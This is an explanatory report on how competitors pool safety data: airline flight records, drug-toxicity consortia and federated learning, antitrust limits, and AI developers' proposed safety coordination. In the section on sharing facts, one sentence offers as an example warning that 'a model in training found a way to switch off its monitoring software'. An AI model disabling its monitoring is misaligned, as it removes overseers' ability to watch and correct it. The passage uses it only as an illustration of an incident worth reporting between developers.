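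The FAA has other ways to find a dangerous airline, including inspections and the summaries that airlines with approved FOQA programmes must give it. If a pool's operator reported its worst member, the pool would probably lose that member's data, and perhaps everyone else's. Keeping the data secret is therefore reasonable when it helps companies learn about shared hazards, as long as a regulator with its own evidence is watching each company. Where no such regulator exists, a confidential pool could leave the public unable to learn that one company is much more dangerous than the rest.

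## Pooling toxicology records while hiding the compounds

MITRE can remove an airline's name from a flight recording and still use the recording to learn why crews descend too fast. Drug companies cannot treat toxicity records the same way, because the compound's chemical structure is both the detail they most want to hide and the one that makes the record useful. A toxicologist learns very little from hearing that an unnamed compound damaged rats' livers. She needs to see its structure to check whether her own company's new compound resembles it, a method known as read-across.

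Companies have found two ways to use the structures without showing them to competitors. They can give the structures to a custodian who keeps them confidential, or they can use federated learning, in which each company keeps its structures in-house while training a joint statistical model with the others.

### Lhasa Limited and the eTOX database

The eTOX project ran from 2010 to 2016 with €18.7 million from the European Union and the drug industry. Thirteen companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, Novartis and Pfizer, searched their archives for old animal studies. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) reports that most of these studies were on paper or in scanned files. Companies had to clear each report legally before anyone could copy out the results. By the end of 2012, three years into the project, only half the companies had contributed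 anything.

The companies chose Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit with a long record of handling confidential chemical data, as their "honest broker". Cases, Briggs and colleagues (2014), in *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*, describe the four classes into which each company sorted its data:

| Class | What the owner shares | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
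| Public | Structure and all available results | Anyone who asks |
| Non-confidential | Structure and toxicity results | All project members |
| Confidential | Toxicity results only | All members see the results, but only Lhasa and the owner hold the structure |
| Private | Nothing | The owner, who can use the data to check the project's models |

In August 2014, 37% of the 1,403 substances in the database were confidential. Members could not search for these by their structures, but researchers building models could use them if they signed a secrecy agreement. The database eventually held 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds.

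Several companies used the database to compare new drug candidates with older compounds. Building models to predict toxicity was harder, because nobody had designed the studies for that purpose. Training a model requires one label per compound, such as "damages the liver" or "does not", but the database might hold several studies of the same compound in different species and at different doses. Liver damage that appears only in dying animals on a huge dose means something different from damage at a low dose. The modellers could use the original scientists' judgement of whether the drug had caused each finding, but they still had to combine findings that were not really comparable.

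### Why old and abandoned compounds came first

A compound's structure usually becomes less sensitive with time. Competitors can look up a drug's structure once it is on sale, and a company that abandoned a project long ago may have no plans left to protect.

Companies sometimes publish a summary of the animal studies for a drug that reaches the market, but rarely for one that does not. A model trained only on published data would therefore have too few examples of failed compounds, which are the most important ones for it to recognise.

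Briggs and colleagues point out that sharing a failed compound's structure can be risky because it would reveal any related compounds the company is still working on. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a recent review, finds that companies are still often unwilling to share even failed compounds.

eTOX's successor, eTRANSAFE, ran into this problem. It aimed to find out which toxic effects in animals predict side effects in people. *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* (Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that companies were donating data faster than before, but that halfway through the project they could not share 91% of the new data with one another, mainly for legal reasons.

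The partners' answer was "partial sharing", in which a company would release a whole animal study but withhold the compound's structure and code name, the protein it acts on, the disease it treats and the company's own name. Such a study cannot be used for read-across, but its untreated animals can serve as controls, as they now do in VICT3R. Researchers can also count how often an effect appears in rats but not dogs. If someone searching the database finds a rare effect, they can ask the owner for more details in confidence. Pognan and colleagues also recommend depositing secret data straight away and reclassifying it as it becomes less sensitive. This is good advice, since the people who understand an old study may have left by the time the company is ready to release it.

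### How MELLODDY trained a joint model

Partial sharing withholds the chemical structures that a model needs to predict toxicity. In MELLODDY, a three-year European project, ten drug companies instead trained a model on their structures without showing them to anyone, including a custodian. The early version of ASIAS worked on a similar principle, with analysts sending questions to the airlines' own servers.

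Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, explain the method. Each company converts its compounds into "fingerprints", long lists of numbers that record which small chemical fragments a molecule contains. The model then makes its predictions in two stages:

prediction for company p = H_p × f(T × fingerprint)

The "trunk", T, is a large table of numbers that all ten companies share. It turns a fingerprint into a general description of the molecule, with the help of a simple function f. The "head", H_p, turns that description into predictions for company p's own laboratory tests. Each company keeps its head private, so competitors do not learn what it tests for. Training repeats these steps:

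1. Each company runs a small batch of its compounds through the model and compares the predictions with its real results.
2. It calculates how to change T and H_p to reduce the errors, and adjusts H_p immediately.
3. It disguises its proposed changes to T by adding secret random numbers, then sends them to a central server.
4. The server adds up the ten sets of changes. Most of the random numbers cancel out.
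5. Each company removes the last of the disguise and applies the combined change to its copy of T.

The cancelling in step 4, called secure aggregation, works because each pair of companies agrees on a secret number, which one adds and the other subtracts. Here is an invented example with three companies and a single number in the trunk:

| Company | Proposed change | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
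|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50 +20 | 74 |
| B | −1 | −50 +70 | 19 |
| C | 3 | −20 −70 | −87 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server gets the right total but cannot recover the 4 that A proposed. In MELLODDY, every company added another number that was hidden from the server, so the server could not read the total either.

### What the ten companies gained

The main results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), describes more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million compounds, from more than 40,000 types of test. Most came from quick screens at a single concentration, which the companies used to help train the model but not to score it.

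All ten companies got better models than they could train alone, but the average gains were small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review, gives the published figures as a share of the distance to a perfect score:

gain = (joint score − own score) ÷ (1 − own score)

The typical gain was 4% for sorting compounds into active and inactive, and 2% for predicting the strength of an effect. On the first task, the companies' own models already scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The 4% is a share of the gap to a perfect score, so a model that scored 0.70 would rise to about 0.712. The share of compounds for which the model could give a confident answer rose more, by a median of 12%. But *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a chemist who took part in early discussions of the project, notes that most of the new confident answers predicted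 that a compound would be inactive.

Oldenhof and colleagues do not say how much of the data concerned safety. All of it came from laboratory tests early in drug research rather than from animal studies, and much of it measured whether compounds acted on their intended targets. Safety data was probably a minority, but *MELLODDY* reports "markedly higher improvements" than average for tests of how the body handles a drug and for safety panels, which check whether a compound acts on proteins it should leave alone. One likely reason is that companies run similar safety tests on very different compounds, so each can learn from the others.

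### What an attacker could still learn

Keeping the structures in-house does not fully protect them, because the changes a company proposes to the trunk depend on the compounds it trained on. The MELLODDY team tested this with a "membership inference" attack, in which someone who already has a structure in mind tries to find out whether a company trained on it. When the attacker could see a single company's changes, the attack was right more than 90% of the time. A competitor could use such an attack to check whether a rival was working on a particular compound.

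Secure aggregation hides each company's changes, but a member can still run the attack on the combined change and learn that somebody used the compound. In a group of ten, any of the other nine members could be the owner. The method offers almost no protection in a very small network, because a group of two leaves only one possible owner. Even in a larger network, the attacker may guess the owner if only one rival works on that kind of chemistry.

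Changes in membership can also help members work out whose compound is whose. If a compound stops being detectable when one company leaves, it was probably that company's. MELLODDY therefore required every company to take part in every round, and Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups. The team rejected differential privacy, which adds noise to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy, because it made the model too inaccurate.

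An outside security firm audited the system, and all ten companies approved it. The audit is reassuring about the software, but the risk analysis assumed that the companies would follow the rules while trying to learn what they could. The team argued that a saboteur would mostly harm its own model. It also concentrated on membership attacks, on the plausible but unproven reasoning that if these failed, more ambitious ones would probably fail too. A company that later publishes its model might also expose its training data, according to *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (2024).

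### Newer and simpler networks

Lhasa has developed a method in which companies share labels rather than changes to a model. Each company trains a private model and uses it to label more than 300,000 public molecules as active or inactive. Lhasa combines the labels, which are then used to train a new model. *Data-driven federated learning in drug discovery with knowledge distillation* (Sabnis and Delaunois, 2025) reports that eight companies tried this and got better models than they could build from their own data.

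Roche's results were less positive. Bassani, Brigo and Andrews-Morger (2023), in *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology*, tested Lhasa's system on five proteins linked to side effects, using compounds that Roche had tested since 2020. The joint models could make confident predictions for more compounds, but Roche's own models were the most accurate for two of the five proteins. One of these was hERG, a channel in heart cells; drugs that block it can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The comparison favoured Lhasa's models, because Roche scored them only on compounds for which they made confident predictions but scored its own models on every compound.

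Four members of eTRANSAFE tried an even simpler method. BASF, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Sanofi each trained a basic model to predict the Ames test, which shows whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. They then exchanged small files listing the models' coefficients and some averages. Rodríguez-Belenguer, Amberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*, combined the four models by vote, counting a compound as mutagenic if at least three agreed. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the vote scored 0.51, the best single model 0.47 and the two weakest 0.27. But when each company tried the other three companies' models on its own compounds, the scores were only 0.15 to 0.33. The researchers consider confidentiality guaranteed because the files contain no structures, but MELLODDY's updates contained none either and still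 revealed compounds. A model this simple probably reveals less, but someone should try to extract compounds from it before other companies rely on the method.

The Berlin company Apheris now runs commercial networks, including one launched in February 2026 with Lundbeck, Orion, Recursion, Servier and others to predict how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs, and whether they are toxic (Apheris, 2026). Apheris' *ADMET NETWORK* reports more than 960,000 measurements from 710 tests and a median improvement for all five members. It also advertises "up to 25% of the gap closed", which is a best case rather than an average. hERG is the only safety test listed so far, with liver toxicity "coming next".

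Apheris' most striking result comes from drug discovery rather than safety. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda jointly refined OpenFold3, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how drugs attach to them. Apheris' *Insights into the unknown* reports that training on 20,167 private structures raised the share of drug molecules the model placed correctly from 28.9% to 46.8%. According to Apheris' *FEDERATED NETWORK*, the joint model also beat every version refined on one company's data. Public databases contain few structures of proteins with drugs attached, which may explain why private data helped so much more than in MELLODDY. Because Apheris sells the service, its customers should repeat such tests on their own compounds.

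### When a small gain is worth the cost

MELLODDY spent $1.189 million on computing in its third year, or about $119,000 per company. Suppose that staff and legal work raise each company's yearly cost to $1 million, and that rejecting a toxic compound before animal studies saves $2 million. A company then breaks even if the joint model catches one extra toxic compound every two years. That means catching an extra 5% of its toxic compounds if ten fail for toxicity each year, or an extra 25% if only two do. Any good compounds the model rejects would reduce the savings.

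A large company could plausibly reach the 5%, especially since MELLODDY's gains were greater for safety tests. A small company has fewer failures to prevent, so it probably needs a cheaper method, such as exchanging simple models. Its accuracy may also improve more, because it starts with less data.

Federated learning suits large numbers of similar laboratory results on compounds that are still secret. For animal studies, a custodian who holds the data in readable form is usually better, because there are only thousands of studies, they differ in design, and toxicologists want to read them as well as make predictions from them. A custodian can also spot mistakes, such as the implausible creatinine readings in the control-animal database, whereas each company in a federated network must find its own errors. Federated learning also cannot supply data from experiments that nobody has done.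 BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) identifies studies in living animals and people as the main shortage.

A custodian that trains models on members' data can also do well. Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying a focused modeling strategy in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx blind challenge* reports that Inductive Bio, which trains on its partners' protected data as well as its own and published results, won a recent blind contest to predict how drugs behave in the body. This shows that a company can win without a federated network, but one contest cannot separate the value of the data from the skill of the modellers.

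### Signs that the exchange is failing

The most obvious danger is that companies contribute only data they do not value. In 2014, most studies in eTOX lasted four weeks or less. Of the studies under 20 days, 66% either did not fully follow formal laboratory standards or gave no information about them. Companies may not have been withholding more valuable data, because the project had asked for common, early studies first. Lhasa could at least see the imbalance and ask for longer studies.

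In a federated network, the encryption that protects good contributions also hides poor ones. The standard way to measure a member's contribution, the Shapley value, compares models trained with and without that member for every combination of members. Ten companies form 1,023 combinations, and training a model for each, one after another, would take about four years at MELLODDY's fastest speed. These comparisons would also undo the privacy protection, because an attacker can identify a company's compounds by comparing models trained with and without that company.

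Networks therefore need rules about what members contribute. Apheris has proposed a minimum of 10,000 data points for common tests, but a company could meet that with thousands of near-copies of one molecule. Apheris' *Where ADMET models break and why federation is the right fix* suggests a better measure, how much new chemistry a member covers. This is hard to check because even the similarity between two companies' compounds is sensitive, as *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains. Each member could instead report how much of a public list of chemical families it covers, and an auditor could check a sample.

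The largest contributor may also decide that it is giving more than it gets. In the Ames project, the company with by far the most data gained least from the vote. But *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development* notes that MELLODDY's large contributors benefited too. Members can check for this problem by repeating Roche's test every year on compounds they have tested since the last round of training. A company has little reason to stay if its own model keeps outperforming the shared one.

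When a custodian holds the records, the warning sign is that the set of confidential ones never shrinks. Pognan and colleagues expected secret records to become shareable as they aged, but a busy legal department has no reason to review old ones. A contract could set a date on which each structure becomes visible to members unless its owner objects in writing.

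## Staying within competition law

The airlines in ASIAS and the drug companies that pool toxicology records have signed agreements with their competitors. Judges and regulators distrust such agreements because companies have often used them to raise prices or avoid the cost of improving a product. A court or regulator is unlikely to object if one drug maker tells another that a compound damages rats' kidneys, but the two companies risk breaking competition law if they also discuss prices, launch dates, or how much safer they intend to make their products.

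### How US courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides alone to delay a product does not violate it, even if its competitors then do the same. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts use two tests. Courts ban some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

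Courts would normally judge an exchange of safety facts under the rule of reason, and its members would have a good chance of winning a lawsuit over it. A cautious lawyer may still advise against the exchange for fear of a suit, because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose an unlawful agreement cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year. The loss would be $120 million, the damages would be $360 million, and the plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies.

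Companies can reduce this risk under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984 to encourage joint research. The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, and courts must apply the rule of reason to such projects. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, or $120 million in the example. The government then publishes a notice of the project, so the partners cannot keep it secret. The act does not cover agreements to restrict output, or exchanges of prices and marketing plans that the research does not require.

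A group can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000 the department gave a favourable answer to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted energy companies to exchange information about threats to their computer systems. A letter is useful evidence of good faith, but private plaintiffs can still sue and the department can change its mind.

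In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC extended the same reasoning to every industry. They said in a joint statement, quoted by the law firm Pillsbury, that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were "not likely to raise antitrust concerns". Such information is usually something like the digital fingerprint of a malicious program, which would not help a competitor set its prices. The agencies' reasoning fits many other kinds of safety data, but the statement covers only cyber threats.

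### The law in December 2026

From 2000, companies could also consult the two agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones", which described arrangements the agencies would not normally challenge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to Pillsbury, they considered the guidelines out of date on matters such as AI and pricing algorithms, and feared companies would rely on safe harbours with no firm basis in law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented. When the agencies opened an inquiry into possible new guidelines in February 2026, the FTC quoted him as saying the withdrawal was "made entirely out of spite and resentment".

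The agencies extended the deadline for comments from 24 April to 21 May. They were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have issued a replacement since. The withdrawal did not make any collaboration illegal, because the guidelines only explained how the agencies would apply the law. But a company that wants to join an exchange now has to work out from court decisions and old letters whether doing so is legal.

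The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies firmer protection when they share information about cyber threats. Companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging signs of an attack, or ways to defend against one, for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI developers could already use the act for relevant research. A developer that found hackers using its model to break into networks could plausibly rely on the act when warning its competitors. It would have more difficulty relying on the act to report that a model had deceived its testers if no attack was involved.

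The act was in force on 5 December 2026, but only until 11 December. Its protections had already lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that a temporary spending bill set the current expiry date. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will not accept a long-term renewal without a provision on speech. An exchange that depends on this act therefore needs a plan for operating without it, such as sharing only the technical data that the 2014 statement covers.

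### How carmakers used joint technical work to avoid competing

A case from the car industry shows how shared work on a safety problem can become illegal. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over devices to reduce air pollution. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to work on the problem together and share their patents without charge. According to the government, they had also agreed that none would install a new device before the others were ready. A company that invented a better device therefore had little to gain from it.

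California's experience supported the accusation. The carmakers had told the state they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In 1964 California approved devices from four outside manufacturers, which meant new cars would need controls a year earlier. The carmakers then found they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment. They settled the case in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the accusation was true. Under the settlement, they promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls and had to license their patents to others free of charge.

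The European case went further. One of the companies confessed, and the regulator reached a decision. Many diesel cars inject a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. A car that uses more fluid can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on the size of the tanks and how far a car could go between refills, and told one another how much fluid they expected their cars to use. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean their exhaust much better than the law required.

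In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel purely for limiting technical development, with no price fixing involved. The Commission also told the companies that they could standardise the opening through which drivers refill the tank of exhaust-cleaning fluid, discuss the fluid's quality, and jointly develop software to control the dose.

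Members of a safety exchange may work together to understand a hazard or make their equipment compatible, but each must remain free to make a safer product than the others, and to do so sooner. The kidney consortium met this condition because no member had to stop looking for a better test. ASIAS also meets it, since its members decide for themselves whether to adopt a remedy.

### How EU law differs

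Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their "object" or "effect". An agreement restricts competition by object if, roughly, it is harmful by its nature, like those that US courts ban outright. But a European company can in principle defend even such an agreement if it brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, imposes only necessary restrictions, and leaves enough competition in place.

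The Commission explains how it applies these rules in its guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors), which it revised in 2023. The guidelines are more detailed than US law on what companies may tell one another. The Commission will normally treat several kinds of exchange as harmful by object, including those about future prices, production capacity, commercial strategy, and future product characteristics that matter to consumers. Those characteristics could easily include a safety feature, as they did in the AdBlue case.

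European companies can also be fined for what they hear from competitors. If a competitor reveals its plans, even at a single meeting, the Commission can presume that every company present used them, unless it clearly objected or reported the matter. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The EU has a separate exemption for joint research, but competitors can use it only if their combined market share is 25% or less. The largest AI developers together probably exceed that limit, so they would have to assess a joint project under the four conditions of Article 101(3) of the EU treaty. An exchange with American and European members should follow the stricter rule on each point, because different rules for different meetings would be hard to enforce.

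### Safeguards for a working exchange

Most of the usual precautions are simple:

- A competition lawyer approves the agenda, attends the meetings, and stops any discussion that drifts towards business plans.
- Members do not exchange prices, costs, customers' names, launch dates or unannounced features.
- A custodian receives each member's data and returns only combined figures or warnings without names.
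- Each member decides alone what to do about a finding, and keeps a record of its reasons.

The second rule is hard to follow because safety records often contain commercial facts. Suppose a drug maker reports liver damage in "a four-week study completed in March to support our June application". Its competitors need to know about the damage and the length of the study, but the dates and the mention of an application reveal the company's timetable, so the custodian should remove them before anyone else reads the report.

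For combined figures, designers can borrow a test that US agencies once applied to surveys of prices and wages in health care. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine data from at least five organisations, with none contributing more than 25%. The agencies withdrew the policy in 2023, so it no longer gives legal protection, but it is still a reasonable guide. ASIAS could often pass the test because it has many airlines. An exchange among six AI developers would fail whenever two of them had nothing to report, or whenever one supplied more than a quarter of the cases. A group that small will have to rely more on removing commercial details than on averages.

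A custodian reduces the risk only if it filters what it receives. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings and handled data for a cartel of plastics-additive makers. It sold no additives, but the European Commission fined it, and the EU's highest court upheld the fines in 2015. A custodian that passes one member's plans to another is helping them collude, even if it also does useful safety work.

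The fourth rule matters most after a serious warning. If three companies learn of the same hazard and all delay their products, an outsider may suspect that they agreed to. Each company can answer that suspicion with a dated record showing that its own staff assessed the hazard and decided to delay without knowing what the others would do.

### Anthropic's request for a waiver

The AI developers' legal dispute is mostly about how fast they should proceed. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on the risks of rapidly improving AI. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He also wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be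 "legally challenging". He proposed that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. The two men may have disagreed less than it seemed. A company can give evaluators access or publish its safety tests without anyone's permission, while a joint limit on progress is legally much riskier. But neither man specified exactly which conversations the companies wanted to have, which a competition lawyer would need to know first.

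Officials were unsympathetic. Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later took a similar view, and describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption rather than a narrow one. The suspicion is that large companies want rules and agreements that would keep smaller competitors out. Ferguson's position is consistent with his support for new guidelines, which would explain the law rather than suspend it as an exemption would.

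On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and they seek triple damages on behalf of all paying subscribers. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

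*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or inside witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

This may not be enough, because the Supreme Court decided in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must present facts that suggest an actual agreement, and executives can praise the same idea in public without committing themselves to it. The plaintiffs may get more help from a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That work is probably lawful if it concerned testing methods, but the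 companies have a serious legal problem if they discussed how long to delay their models. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### Sharing a warning and agreeing to slow down

The legal risk depends mainly on what the developers promise one another. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme. The table adds the simpler case in which developers only share a warning:

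| Arrangement | What the developers agree to | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| One reports a hazard, and each decides alone how to respond | Sharing information | Low, if the report omits business plans |
| Each pauses by its own decision | Nothing | Low |
| Each separately hires the same auditor, who can order all of them to pause | Nothing directly, but a court could infer an agreement | Moderate |
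| All promise to pause together | Limiting output | High, and perhaps illegal whatever the reason |

The arrangement in the third row resembles one that courts have condemned. In the 1990s Toys "R" Us separately persuaded several toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Each accepted on the understanding that its competitors would too, and a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that this amounted to an agreement among the toy makers. Developers that hired a common auditor only because the others had done so would face a similar argument.

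Felstead also points out that the features that would make a joint pause effective would help a plaintiff prove it was an agreement. To trust one another, the developers would need written terms, inspections and penalties for cheating. They also could not safely defend the pause by arguing that slower progress is safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more lenient if the danger were a catastrophe that also threatened people who had never bought the product, but no developer can count on that.

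Sharing facts is much safer, although sharing test results for unreleased models comes close to the legal limit. The results also show how capable the next product will be, which may count as a future product characteristic under the EU guidelines. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already released, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. Developers could instead tell a custodian about a danger and let it warn the others without naming the developer, the model, its scores or its release date. The custodian could report, for example, that "a model in training found a way to switch off its monitoring software" and describe the method so that the others could check their own systems.

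The US Chamber of Commerce polled antitrust experts in November, and most thought that existing law could handle safety cooperation. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gives their answers anonymously and without a count. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, and several suggested business review letters. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. In the early 1980s, for example, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting with new voters to keep plastic pipes out of a US safety code. The Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so the answers do not show that the experts would object to exchanging safety facts alone.

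Miller, a practising lawyer, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Developers could test this by asking the Justice Department for a letter about a specific plan to share information on incidents and test methods. The department might refuse or take months, but the developers would still learn from its questions which parts of the plan concerned it.

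Legislation could protect developers that slow down together. Felstead notes that if Congress required developers to stop work when a model became too dangerous, a developer that obeyed would be following the law rather than conspiring with its competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Informal encouragement from officials would not give the same protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices, even though the companies said federal officials had known and approved. Developers can start exchanging warnings while Congress debates a speed limit, provided they make no promises about speed in the exchange.

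## Acting on what the data show: aviation's record and the 2025 Washington collision

A lawful data exchange can still fail if nobody acts on its findings. US airlines have chosen safety measures jointly since 1997, and deaths on their flights have fallen steeply, but most of that decline came before ASIAS began pooling flight recordings. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, although ASIAS had access to years of data showing how often airliners and helicopters came close together there.

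### How the Commercial Aviation Safety Team works

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died. A White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) adopted that goal. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described its methods in AeroSafety World (2007). The members, who include airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies, send officials senior enough to commit their organisations. They work in four steps:

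1. **Study accidents.** Experts take well-documented accidents of one type, reconstruct the sequence of events in each, and list what could have interrupted it. The first group studied ten crashes in which the crew had flown into the ground, and found 106 possible remedies.
2. **Rank the remedies.** A second group judges which remedies would work and whether airlines could afford them and introduce them in time. It merges the best into a few projects. The 106 remedies became eight.
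3. **Commit.** A written plan names who will do what, by when and at what cost. Joining is voluntary, but members expect one another to carry out what they have agreed.
4. **Measure.** A permanent group of analysts estimates how much risk each project removes and tracks how widely airlines have adopted it.

The analysts do this by replaying past accidents. In outline:

risk removed = sum over past accidents of (severity × chance that the project would have prevented the accident × share of flights covered)

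CAST measures severity in planeloads, so a crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and one that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. Suppose those were the only two accidents on record, and a new cockpit alarm would have had a 30% chance of preventing the first and an 80% chance of preventing the second. The alarm would remove (0.3 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5 of the 1.25 planeloads, or 40% of the risk. If half of all flights had the alarm, it would remove 20%.

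By October 2007 the team had approved 65 projects and completed 40. Matthews put the cost of the plan at $540 million over 13 years. He expected it to reduce the average cost of accidents from $90 per flight to $32, which would save more than $670 million a year. The team turned down other proposals because they would have cost a lot and added little safety.

A method based on past accidents is poorly suited to finding hazards that have not yet caused one. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) ranks 14 types of airline accident, and midair collision is not among them. CAST had once assigned a group to study midair collisions along with other "remaining" risks, but the ranking provided no reason to revisit midair collisions.

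### Where the 83% figure comes from

CAST's analysts estimated that its projects had removed 73% of the risk by the end of September 2007. That number came from a review of old accidents, so it depends on experts' guesses about what each project would have prevented. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives a higher figure, an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a US commercial flight from 1998 to 2008, but does not explain the calculation. The 83% can't come from simply comparing those two years, because the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists one death in 1998 and three in 2008.

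Deaths in a single year are a poor measure of safety, since one crash can kill hundreds of people. In the same table, deaths averaged 130 a year from 1990 to 1996 and 16 a year from 2002 to 2008, a fall of 88%. These periods leave out 2001, when 531 people died, many of them in the September 11 attacks. The choice of years affects the result, but the improvement was clearly large.

### How much credit the pooled data deserve

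ASIAS began in October 2007, the month after the period covered by the 73% estimate ended, so its pooled flight recordings explain almost none of the decline. Until then CAST had worked mainly from accident reports, and only its later groups had begun to study incidents in which nobody was hurt.

Better equipment explains part of the fall. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) noted that no aircraft with a working terrain warning system had ever flown into the ground under its crew's control. CAST deserves some credit for this equipment because its projects included cockpit improvements. The FAA credits the 83% fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

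Flying was also becoming safer elsewhere. MIT News reports a study by Arnold Barnett, who found one passenger death per 1.3 million boardings worldwide in 1988–1997 and one per 2.7 million in the next decade, a fall of 52%. If US risk started at 100 and would have fallen by the same share anyway, it would have reached 48, and other causes would explain the further fall to 17, a cut of about 65%. This calculation is rough because the US and worldwide figures may not measure risk in the same way. The rest of the world is also an imperfect comparison because other countries adopted CAST's remedies. China, for example, committed to 27 of them. Still, US risk fell more than the general trend would suggest, and joint work on remedies is a plausible reason.

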